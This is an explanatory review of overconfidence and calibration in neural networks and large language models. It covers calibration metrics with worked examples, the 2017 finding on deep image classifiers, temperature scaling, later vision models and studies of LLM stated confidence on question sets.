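# Overconfidence in large language models: the evidence, the causes and the contrast with older neural networks

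## What it means for a model to be overconfident

Overconfidence in a machine-learning model is the amount by which its average confidence in its answers exceeds the share of those answers that are right. A model that gives its answers a probability of 90% on average, and gets 70% of them right, is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it gets 95% right, it is underconfident by 5 points. The definition comes from psychologists' studies of human judgement, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machines. The best-known finding of overconfidence in neural networks comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that the image classifiers of the time gave their labels higher probabilities than their accuracy warranted. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots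 such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now said to be overconfident too. That claim is harder to state precisely, and harder still to test, because these models produce text instead of labels and go through several kinds of training.

Confidence matters because people and programs act on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one gives low confidence to the 10% it gets wrong, a user can check those answers and rely on the rest. If the other gives every answer the same confidence, the user can't use that confidence to tell its errors from its correct answers.

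### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy at every level of confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the weather forecast as an example: over all the days with a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. For a model that answers questions, the condition is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

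A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level. One wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because one in five such answers should be wrong. Calibration can only be judged over a set of answers, and it depends on which questions are in the set. A model can be well calibrated on trivia and poorly calibrated on law.

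Researchers can't check the condition at every value of p with a finite number of answers, so they sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots the results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far below the diagonal may be based on only a few.

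### One example, several measures

Suppose a model answers 40 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 20 of its answers, of which 14 are right, and 60% to the other 20, of which 12 are right. On a reliability diagram, the first group is a point well below the diagonal (confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.7) and the second is a point on it (confidence and accuracy both 0.6).

The usual single-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

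ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Here it is ½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10. Overconfidence needs no bins:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10

The two figures are equal only because all the errors in this example are in the same direction. If 18 of the 90% answers and 16 of the 60% answers had been right, ECE would still be 0.10, but overconfidence would be −0.10, because ECE uses absolute values and so discards the sign. If 14 of the 90% answers and 16 of the 60% answers had been right, the errors in the two bins would cancel and overconfidence would be zero, while ECE would be 0.20. Michael and colleagues therefore report both measures.

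The Brier score is the mean, over all answers, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one; at 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The total in the example is 14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 = 9.8, which gives a mean of 0.245 over 40 answers. Log loss (also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy) takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. The average log loss in the example is 0.72.

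Log loss and the Brier score are both proper losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the last term vanishes only when q equals p. Plenty of reasonable-looking losses fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the absolute difference |outcome − q| as a counterexample. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% costs 0.42 on average and reporting 100% costs only 0.30, so training on this loss would push a model towards certainty. (Statisticians say "scoring rule" for "loss", and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) warns that part of the literature flips the sign, so that higher scores are better.)

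AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence figures, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The example has 26 right and 14 wrong answers, which make 364 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 112 pairs and ties in 180, so the AUROC is (112 + 90) / 364, or about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for chance.

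The table keeps the 40 answers as they are and changes only the confidence the model gives to the two groups of 20.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 99% and 98% | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.339 | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| 65% and 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

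The first three rows rank the answers identically but differ greatly in calibration. The last row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a degenerate case, which a model can easily produce by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model can also rank answers perfectly while being badly calibrated. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it is overconfident by 47 points. A user who knew to set a threshold at 97% could still separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.

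### Weak points of ECE

Calibration papers report ECE more often than any other measure, but its value depends heavily on the bins. In Pavlovic's toy example of nine predictions, five equal-width bins give an ECE of 0.104, while ten give either 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin includes a confidence of exactly 0.70. Binning conventions also differ between serious studies, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Michael and colleagues, for example, add an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100%, while others put an equal number of answers in each bin.

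Small tests also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in its 80% confidence bin, their accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average through luck alone. With a thousand answers, the average difference is about one point. ECE includes these differences as error, so it shrinks as the test grows even if the model stays the same. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this among several defects.

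Standard ECE also uses only the probability of the model's top answer. Suppose two networks in self-driving cars both assign 60% to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 40% to "animal" and the other to "person". This difference doesn't affect their ECE, though a car ought to behave differently in the two cases.

Calibration scores also depend on accuracy, which makes models hard to compare, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and its accuracy a is below q, its ECE is q − a. Two models that both give 95% confidence every time, one right on 90% of questions and the other on 60%, get ECEs of 0.05 and 0.35, although they assign confidence in exactly the same way. The Brier score has the same bias at confidences above 50%. So does the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so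 a model can become less overconfident on this measure merely by learning more facts. Yang and colleagues propose, among other corrections, comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. When they controlled for accuracy, the model with the better raw score was often the worse calibrated of the two.

### One confidence or four

All these measures assume that each answer comes with a confidence, which is easy to get from an image classifier. The network computes a score for every label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's confidence is the highest probability, in this case 67%.

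A language model also ends in a softmax, but its labels are tokens, the words and word fragments it generates one at a time. The probability that a token comes next differs from the probability that an answer is true. Researchers have at least four ways to obtain a confidence estimate from a language model.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the token likelihood. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, took the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. The likelihood of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it. Five tokens at 90% each multiply to 59%, so an answer can get a low likelihood just for being long. Many studies take the geometric mean instead,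 which brings the figure back to 90%. Variation in wording is a worse problem than length. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability is split among these versions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this example to show why there is no obvious way to combine token probabilities into a confidence in the answer's meaning.

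Semantic confidence combines the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. The grouping goes back to *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which samples several answers to a question, clusters them by meaning and sums the likelihoods in each cluster. Nakkiran and colleagues instead run the model on the same question many times, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, and take the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven of ten replies amount to Paris, two to Rome and one to Berlin, the model's semantic confidence in Paris is 70%. The drawback is that every question needs many runs.

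Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They have the model answer a question, then give it a new prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). This is also a token likelihood, but because it is the likelihood of a verdict, it isn't split among the many possible wordings of the answer. It still varies with the prompt. On short-answer tasks, Kadavath and colleagues got better verdicts when they first showed the model several of its other attempts at the question.

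Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when a user asks for it. Michael and colleagues had models write a number between 0 and 1 for each option. A model can also express doubt in words such as "probably", which someone then has to translate into a number. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the range that each phrase suggested to them. Makers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, so outsiders have to rely on stated confidence and repeated sampling.

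These readings can differ for the same answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token likelihood in 30 open models and found an average question-level correlation of only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers one reason. In four models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token likelihood was more closely related to correctness.

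The same measure can show a model to be underconfident or overconfident, depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token likelihood of fixed answers from five chat models on four question sets, changing only the text that came before the answers. After the bare question, the likelihood averaged 0.15 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answers, it averaged 0.73 and was above accuracy in all 20. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the measure and, for token likelihood, the prompt.

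### How a chat model is made

The confidence of a chat model may also depend on its stage of training. Developers first train a network to predict each next token in a very large body of text, using log loss to measure its predictions. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into an instruction-tuned one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still uses log loss but trains on example answers; according to *Controllable AI* (2026), it mostly shapes how the model responds and adds little raw ability. Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's preferences and scores the first network's answers. Direct preference optimisation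 (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, such as whether a sum is correct. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate models for the whole sequence in *Olmo 3*: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of initial training and two shorter rounds on selected text, followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR. The stages up to and including SFT use log loss, which is a proper loss for the next token. In RLVR, a simple right-or-wrong reward is the same for a correct answer whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

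## Overconfidence in older neural networks

Early neural networks gave fairly accurate probabilities, at least on small problems. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten machine-learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems, such as telling the letter O from other letters, and trained each model on only 4,000 examples. The neural networks' points lay close to the diagonal on reliability diagrams, meaning that their predicted probabilities roughly matched how often the answer was yes. Boosted trees, which add up the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines made predictions that were too far from 0 and 1. Naive Bayes made predictions that were too close to 0 or 1, because it treats every feature as independent evidence. Features usually overlap, so it counts the same evidence several times.

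Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana then tried to correct each method's probabilities using 1,000 further examples. They used Platt scaling, which passes a model's output through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression, which fits a staircase of any rising shape. Both techniques greatly improved the probabilities from boosted trees and support vector machines. They made those from neural networks slightly worse, because there was little to correct and the S-curve fitted badly near 0 and 1. For each problem, the diagrams show the best-calibrated of many networks of different sizes, so they show only that a small network can be well calibrated. But when the two researchers instead picked models by their performance on held-out data, uncorrected neural networks were still among the three best methods.

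### The finding of 2017

Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues ran a similar check on the networks of their day and got a different result. Their main example uses CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in 100 classes, with 10,000 photographs reserved for testing. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from the mid-2010s. LeNet classified 55% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 4.85%, while the ResNet classified 72% correctly and had an ECE of 16.53%. The ResNet's reliability diagram shows that its error was mostly overconfidence, so its average confidence was roughly 89%.

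That ResNet was the worst of the 19 combinations of network and dataset in the study. Most of the others had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The table shows some of the combinations, and its last column gives the ECE after temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues recommend.

| Network | Task | Test error | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
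| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 15.6% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Deep averaging network | News articles, 20 topics | 20.1% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Deep averaging network | Reuters articles, 8 topics | 3.0% | 0.85% | 0.91% |
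| TreeLSTM | Film reviews, good or bad | 11.8% | 6.63% | 1.84% |

A network's error rate is the ceiling on its overconfidence, because a network that gave 100% confidence to every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Dividing the ECE column by the error column shows how close each network came to that ceiling. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet reached 74% of it and LeNet 19%, although the ResNet's ECE was only 1.6 points higher. On CIFAR-100 the shares were 59% and 11%. The 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet was much less extreme, at 25%.

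Four of the 19 combinations involved text. They used either a deep averaging network, which averages numerical representations of an article's words and passes the result through a few layers, or a TreeLSTM, which processes a sentence along the branches of its grammatical structure. Apart from the network for Reuters articles, which made few errors, the text classifiers were about as badly calibrated as the image classifiers. The problem was therefore not limited to images, or to the convolutional layers (small pattern detectors that slide across a picture) in most image networks of the time. But these text models still chose from a fixed list of labels, so their results don't show whether models that generate text are overconfident.

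Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one ingredient of a network at a time:

- **Depth.** They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and ECE on CIFAR-100 grew substantially, although classification error can fall as networks get deeper.
- **Width.** They fixed the depth at 14 layers and added filters to each layer, with the same effect on ECE. Even the smallest networks in both experiments were somewhat miscalibrated.
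- **Batch normalisation.** This technique keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training, and it made very deep networks practical. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly and worsened calibration, at high and low learning rates alike.
- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Developers had largely stopped relying on it: the best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much as their predecessors. In the 110-layer ResNet, less weight decay meant worse calibration. More of it kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

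The paper says it "cannot claim causality", and its conclusion leaves the reasons for these trends to future work. This is a fair description of the evidence. Each experiment is a reasonable test of whether a factor matters in one network on one dataset, but none shows why it matters. Nor do the experiments show how much of the difference between LeNet and the ResNet each factor accounts for, since those two networks differ in many ways at once.

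### How log loss can produce overconfidence

The mechanism that Guo and colleagues propose starts with log loss, which shrinks as the network gives an image's right label a higher probability. A softmax can bring that probability close to 100% but never all the way, so some loss always remains to be reduced, even on an image that the network already classifies correctly.

Early in training, a network that sorts images into two classes can lower its loss by labelling more of them correctly. A large network eventually gets nearly all its training images right, and can then lower the loss only by raising its confidence. For example, if its scores for an image are 4.6 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one, the softmax gives the right label a probability of 0.99, and the log loss is 0.010. Multiplying all the scores by 1.5 changes them to 6.9 and 0, which raises the probability to 0.999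 and lowers the loss to 0.001 without changing the chosen label.

Raising confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the loss on a wrong answer from 4.6 to 6.9, which cancels the reduction in loss on about 254 correct answers. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if fewer than about one answer in 255 is wrong. A network that has fitted its training images perfectly gets none of them wrong, so the change always lowers its training loss. More than a quarter of the ResNet's answers on the CIFAR-100 test images were wrong, so the same change would increase the loss there, but training does not use those images.

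This account explains three of the four factors. Deeper and wider networks can fit every training image and then push their scores further apart, while weight decay keeps the weights small, which also keeps the scores small. Guo and colleagues had no such explanation for batch normalisation.

They also observed the process in a single training run of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a tenth of its previous value. Test error and test log loss both fell immediately. Test log loss then rose while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the network was making fewer mistakes but the average mistake added more to the loss.

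Overfitting normally means that a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Here the network overfitted in its probabilities but not in its choice of labels. Developers who judged networks by accuracy had no reason to stop training when log loss was lowest, since further training made the network more accurate.

### Temperature scaling

If training has made all the scores too large by about the same factor, dividing them by that factor should repair the probabilities. This is temperature scaling. The temperature T is a single positive number, and every score is divided by it before the softmax:

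probability of label k = exp(score of k / T) / Σ exp(score of j / T), summed over all labels j

With two labels and scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence is 0.98 at T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. At T = 2 the scores become 2 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.88. At T = 0.5 it rises above 0.999. Very high temperatures spread the probability evenly over all labels. The label with the highest score stays the same at every temperature, so accuracy does not change.

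Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples kept out of training. The search takes a fraction of a second and doesn't change the network. Suppose a network gives its chosen label a score of 4 and the only other label a score of 0 on every held-out image, and is right 88% of the time. Log loss is a proper loss, so it is lowest when the reported confidence is 0.88, which requires a temperature of about 2.

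On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and log loss from 1.50 to 1.04. The ResNet was far more accurate than LeNet, but before scaling its log loss was only a little better than LeNet's 1.66 because overconfidence offset most of the benefit of its higher accuracy.

More elaborate corrections did no better on images. Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier. On CIFAR-100 it reached an ECE of 1.32%, with nearly identical multipliers. Matrix scaling lets every label's score influence every other's. With 100 labels it has about ten thousand parameters, and it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised ECE to 25.49%. Histogram binning, which replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there, lowered ECE to 2.66% but changed many of the chosen labels, and test error rose from 27.8% to 34.8%. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration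 in these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that one number described most of it. Consistent with this, the best temperature rose steadily during their training runs.

Adjusting confidence with a single number can't correct a network that is too confident on some kinds of image and not confident enough on others. The method also assumes that the held-out examples used to set the number resemble those the network will be given later. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, and later work has tested it rigorously.

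Temperature scaling also changes how long to train a network. Early stopping, a common practice, keeps the version of a network with the lowest log loss on held-out data. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits that loss into calibration error, which a correction can remove afterwards, and refinement error, which remains after the best possible correction. The two errors reach their minimums at different stages of training, so the version with the lowest total loss doesn't minimize either one. The paper proposes fitting a temperature after every pass through the data, keeping the version with the lowest loss after that correction, and calibrating it at the end. This gave a lower loss on test examples across several kinds of network and data. For the 2017 run, this means a developer can keep training to improve accuracy and correct the probabilities later.

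### The generalisation gap

The mechanism above implies that a network should be overconfident on new data and not on its training data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, built a more general account on that difference. They start from an inequality that holds for any model:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

They then make two claims about networks trained with log loss. One is that training ECE is close to zero, even while the network still makes many errors on its training data. The other is that the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. Together the claims put a ceiling on miscalibration:

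test ECE ≤ |test error − training error|, approximately

A network that does about as well on new data as on its training data should therefore be well calibrated, whatever its size or design.

We can expect low training ECE because training tends to correct overall overconfidence on the training data. If a network were overconfident in this way, dividing all its scores by a single number above 1, called a temperature, would lower its training loss. This argument only rules out errors that a single temperature could fix. Carrell and colleagues don't prove either claim. They describe both as informal regularities that hold in most settings and leave the exact scope open.

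Their central experiment varies only whether a network sees the same images more than once. The networks learn to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a collection of over five million images that a generative model produced in the style of CIFAR-10. One small Vision Transformer trained on 10,000 images 100 times each, and another trained on a million different images once each, so both processed a million images in total.

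With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout training and ended near zero. With repeated images, it followed the same path for roughly the first 500 batches (small groups of images, with the weights adjusted after each group) and then climbed. Reliability diagrams from training on repeated images show that at batch 608 the network still got more than 20% of test images wrong but was well calibrated. By batch 992, most of its confidence figures were above 0.9 and it had become overconfident. By batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were both close to zero, but its test ECE was close to its test error, which means it was nearly 100% confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

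This is better evidence for the mechanism than the 2017 training run, because the two networks had the same design, loss and amount of training. When every image is new, the network can't memorise the answers, so its overconfident mistakes keep adding to the training loss. When images repeat, the network eventually gets them all right, and there are no mistakes left to add to the loss. Carrell and colleagues also trained networks on sets of between 500 and 10,000 repeated images, and the final ECE rose in a nearly straight line with the final test error. The ceiling held for ResNets, Vision Transformers and four other types of network, and for a version of the task with ten classes. However, all these tests used small artificial images and no data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images.

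The ceiling set by the generalisation gap only partly explains the 2017 result. If the 110-layer ResNet had fitted its training images almost perfectly, its gap was close to its test error of 28 points, well above its ECE of 16.53%. But the ceiling doesn't determine how far below it a network will fall. Among networks that all fit their training data perfectly, the more accurate ones have smaller gaps and so lower ceilings, yet Guo and colleagues found that ECE rose as they made networks deeper and wider. Explaining that rise also requires knowing how much further apart each network's scores move after it has fitted the data.

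Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, examine exactly this quantity. The margin of an example is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. For a problem with K labels, they prove that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of exp(−margin)

where the margin is the smallest one that the example keeps under slight changes to the image. Once every training example has a large positive margin, the right-hand side is tiny, so training ECE must be tiny too. On new data the bound is of little use. Each mistake has a negative margin and adds more than 1 to the sum, so with ten labels the bound exceeds 1 as soon as more than a ninth of the answers are wrong, and ECE can never exceed 1 anyway. The asymmetry matters more than the bound itself: training enlarges the margins of the examples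 it has seen, and nothing corrects the confident mistakes on the others.

Their experiments trained small networks on CIFAR-10, some of them with Muon. Muon is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting the weights, that evens out the size of the adjustments in different directions. It produced unusually large margins on the training images, a training ECE near zero and severe overconfidence on test images. The older problem of overconfidence is therefore still easy to reproduce in 2026 if a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset. The same experiments qualify the first claim of Carrell and colleagues, because under several optimisers training ECE did not stay close to zero. It started low, rose in the middle of training and fell again only later.

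### Vision networks since 2017

By 2021 the best image classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) evaluated 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The best included Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with an architecture designed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which also works without convolutions. BiT, a family of very large ResNets, did well too. Most models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary test images.

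Model size affected calibration less than the 2017 experiments had suggested. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE but clearly fewer errors. A large Vision Transformer, for example, got 11.8% of ImageNet images wrong with an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one got 19.4% wrong with an ECE of 1.0%. On images with added blur, noise or other corruptions, larger models were better calibrated in most families. The amount of pretraining, an initial round of training on a larger collection of images, had no consistent effect on calibration. BiT models of the same size, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, all had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling.

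Minderer and colleagues inferred by elimination that architecture must be a major factor, and they present the role of convolutions as speculation. Their results for BiT suggest that training matters too. After temperature scaling, BiT models followed the same pattern as the ResNets that Guo and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. The two generations of ResNet therefore differed largely in their overall level of confidence, which depends on training.

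Label smoothing acts directly on the mechanism identified in 2017 by lowering the training target for the right label from 100% to something slightly less. With 100 labels and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the target is 95.05% for the right label and 0.05% for each of the others. Raising confidence in a correct answer from 99% to 99.9% then increases the training loss, so training no longer keeps pushing the network's scores apart. But a network that classifies all its training images correctly with 95% confidence is underconfident on them. In the study by Minderer and colleagues, the only family trained with label smoothing, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was the only one with strong underconfidence. When they trained networks with different amounts of smoothing and then applied temperature scaling, the networks without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of image corruption. They therefore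 advise leaving out label smoothing and correcting the temperature after training.

Pretraining looks more helpful when compared with no pretraining at all. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including mammograms, tissue samples and photographs from wildlife cameras. Those that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those that started from random weights. This doesn't contradict the results for BiT, since every BiT model in that comparison had some pretraining. It also fits the idea of the generalisation gap, because a network that starts with useful features can do well on new images without memorising its training set. However, the two groups also differed in architecture, so pretraining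 may not explain the whole difference. In a parallel result outside vision, *Beyond Accuracy* reports that five recent foundation models for time series tend to be neither systematically overconfident nor underconfident.

Some later image classifiers are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which it compared with three older types. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094 (9.4%), which implies an average confidence of about 77%. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling also reduced underconfidence, with a temperature below 1 instead of above it. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

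Underconfidence can be mistaken for robustness. When test images differ from the training images, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident network and improves that of an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, the ECE of the three newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling can remove this benefit. A temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images removed EVA's underconfidence, but on the two most heavily corrupted versions of the images, it left EVA with a higher ECE than without any correction, by 0.018 and 0.034. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out images resemble the ones the network has to classify, and here they no longer did.

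The pattern on ImageNet didn't carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the networks on breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The convolutional networks, the old ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four tasks, so the advantage Minderer and colleagues had seen for networks without convolutions disappeared. On corrupted skin images, ECE again rose with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues take this as a sign that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from the training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the architecture. They did not vary pretraining, augmentation and regularisation (methods such as weight decay that restrain a network's fit) separately, so it is still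 unknown which of these produced the underconfidence. But the same designs behaved differently after different training, so the overconfidence of 2017 was a property of one generation of networks and the way people trained them, not of neural networks in general.

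## What studies of question answering have measured

Language models that answer questions and state a confidence are overconfident on average, but the average combines large errors in both directions. The main evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who gave six sets of English questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They registered their planned analyses in advance, which left them less room to choose a measure after seeing the results. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, a gap of nine points. (Counting every question in the published tables equally gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap.)

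The table splits the result by question set. Each figure is an average over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Right | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is correct | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
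| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Reading passages from a college entrance test | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |

On the two easiest question sets, every model was underconfident except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which was slightly overconfident on both. The headline figure therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a study that used only the college entrance test would have found that language models are generally underconfident.

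The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and both Gemini models, solved 95% to 97% of them. The other seven solved 29% to 45%. Their average confidence was between 64% and 90%, which made them overconfident by 26 to 55 percentage points, while o3 was underconfident by 15 points on the same 86 puzzles. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable format, which reduced this set from 230 questions to 86, the largest reduction of any set.

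HaluEval measures something slightly different from the other sets. Each model received a question with an answer, was told that the answer was its own, and gave the probability that it was correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. A positive difference here means that a model accepted too many false answers, which isn't quite the same as placing too much trust in answers it produced itself. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied answers an average probability of 96%, while o3 gave them 54%, close to the 52% that were correct.

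### LifeEval: a test with known odds

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to set the difficulty of each question exactly, whereas in most tests the difficulty is unknown until models have tried the questions. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess the age of death and state the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, a model may have to guess the age at which a 25-year-old American man will die, and say how likely the guess is to be within five years.

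US life tables give the correct probability for any guess. If the guess is age k and the allowed error is r years, then

chance of success = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and S(i) is the chance that the person in the question lives to age i. S(i) is the product of the chances of surviving each year from the person's present age to i. For example, if 60% of men aged 25 reach 78, and 5% of those die at that age, then 3% of the 25-year-olds die at 78. The chance that the guess succeeds is the sum of these figures for every age within the allowed error.

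Every question also has a best possible guess, and the chance that this guess is right measures how easy the question is. That chance averages 56.8% over the whole test. The models' guesses had an average chance of 48% to 55% of being right, and ten of the eleven models were above 53%, so nearly all of them guessed about as well as possible. The models therefore differ mostly in their confidence, and differences in accuracy, which can distort comparisons of calibration, matter little here.

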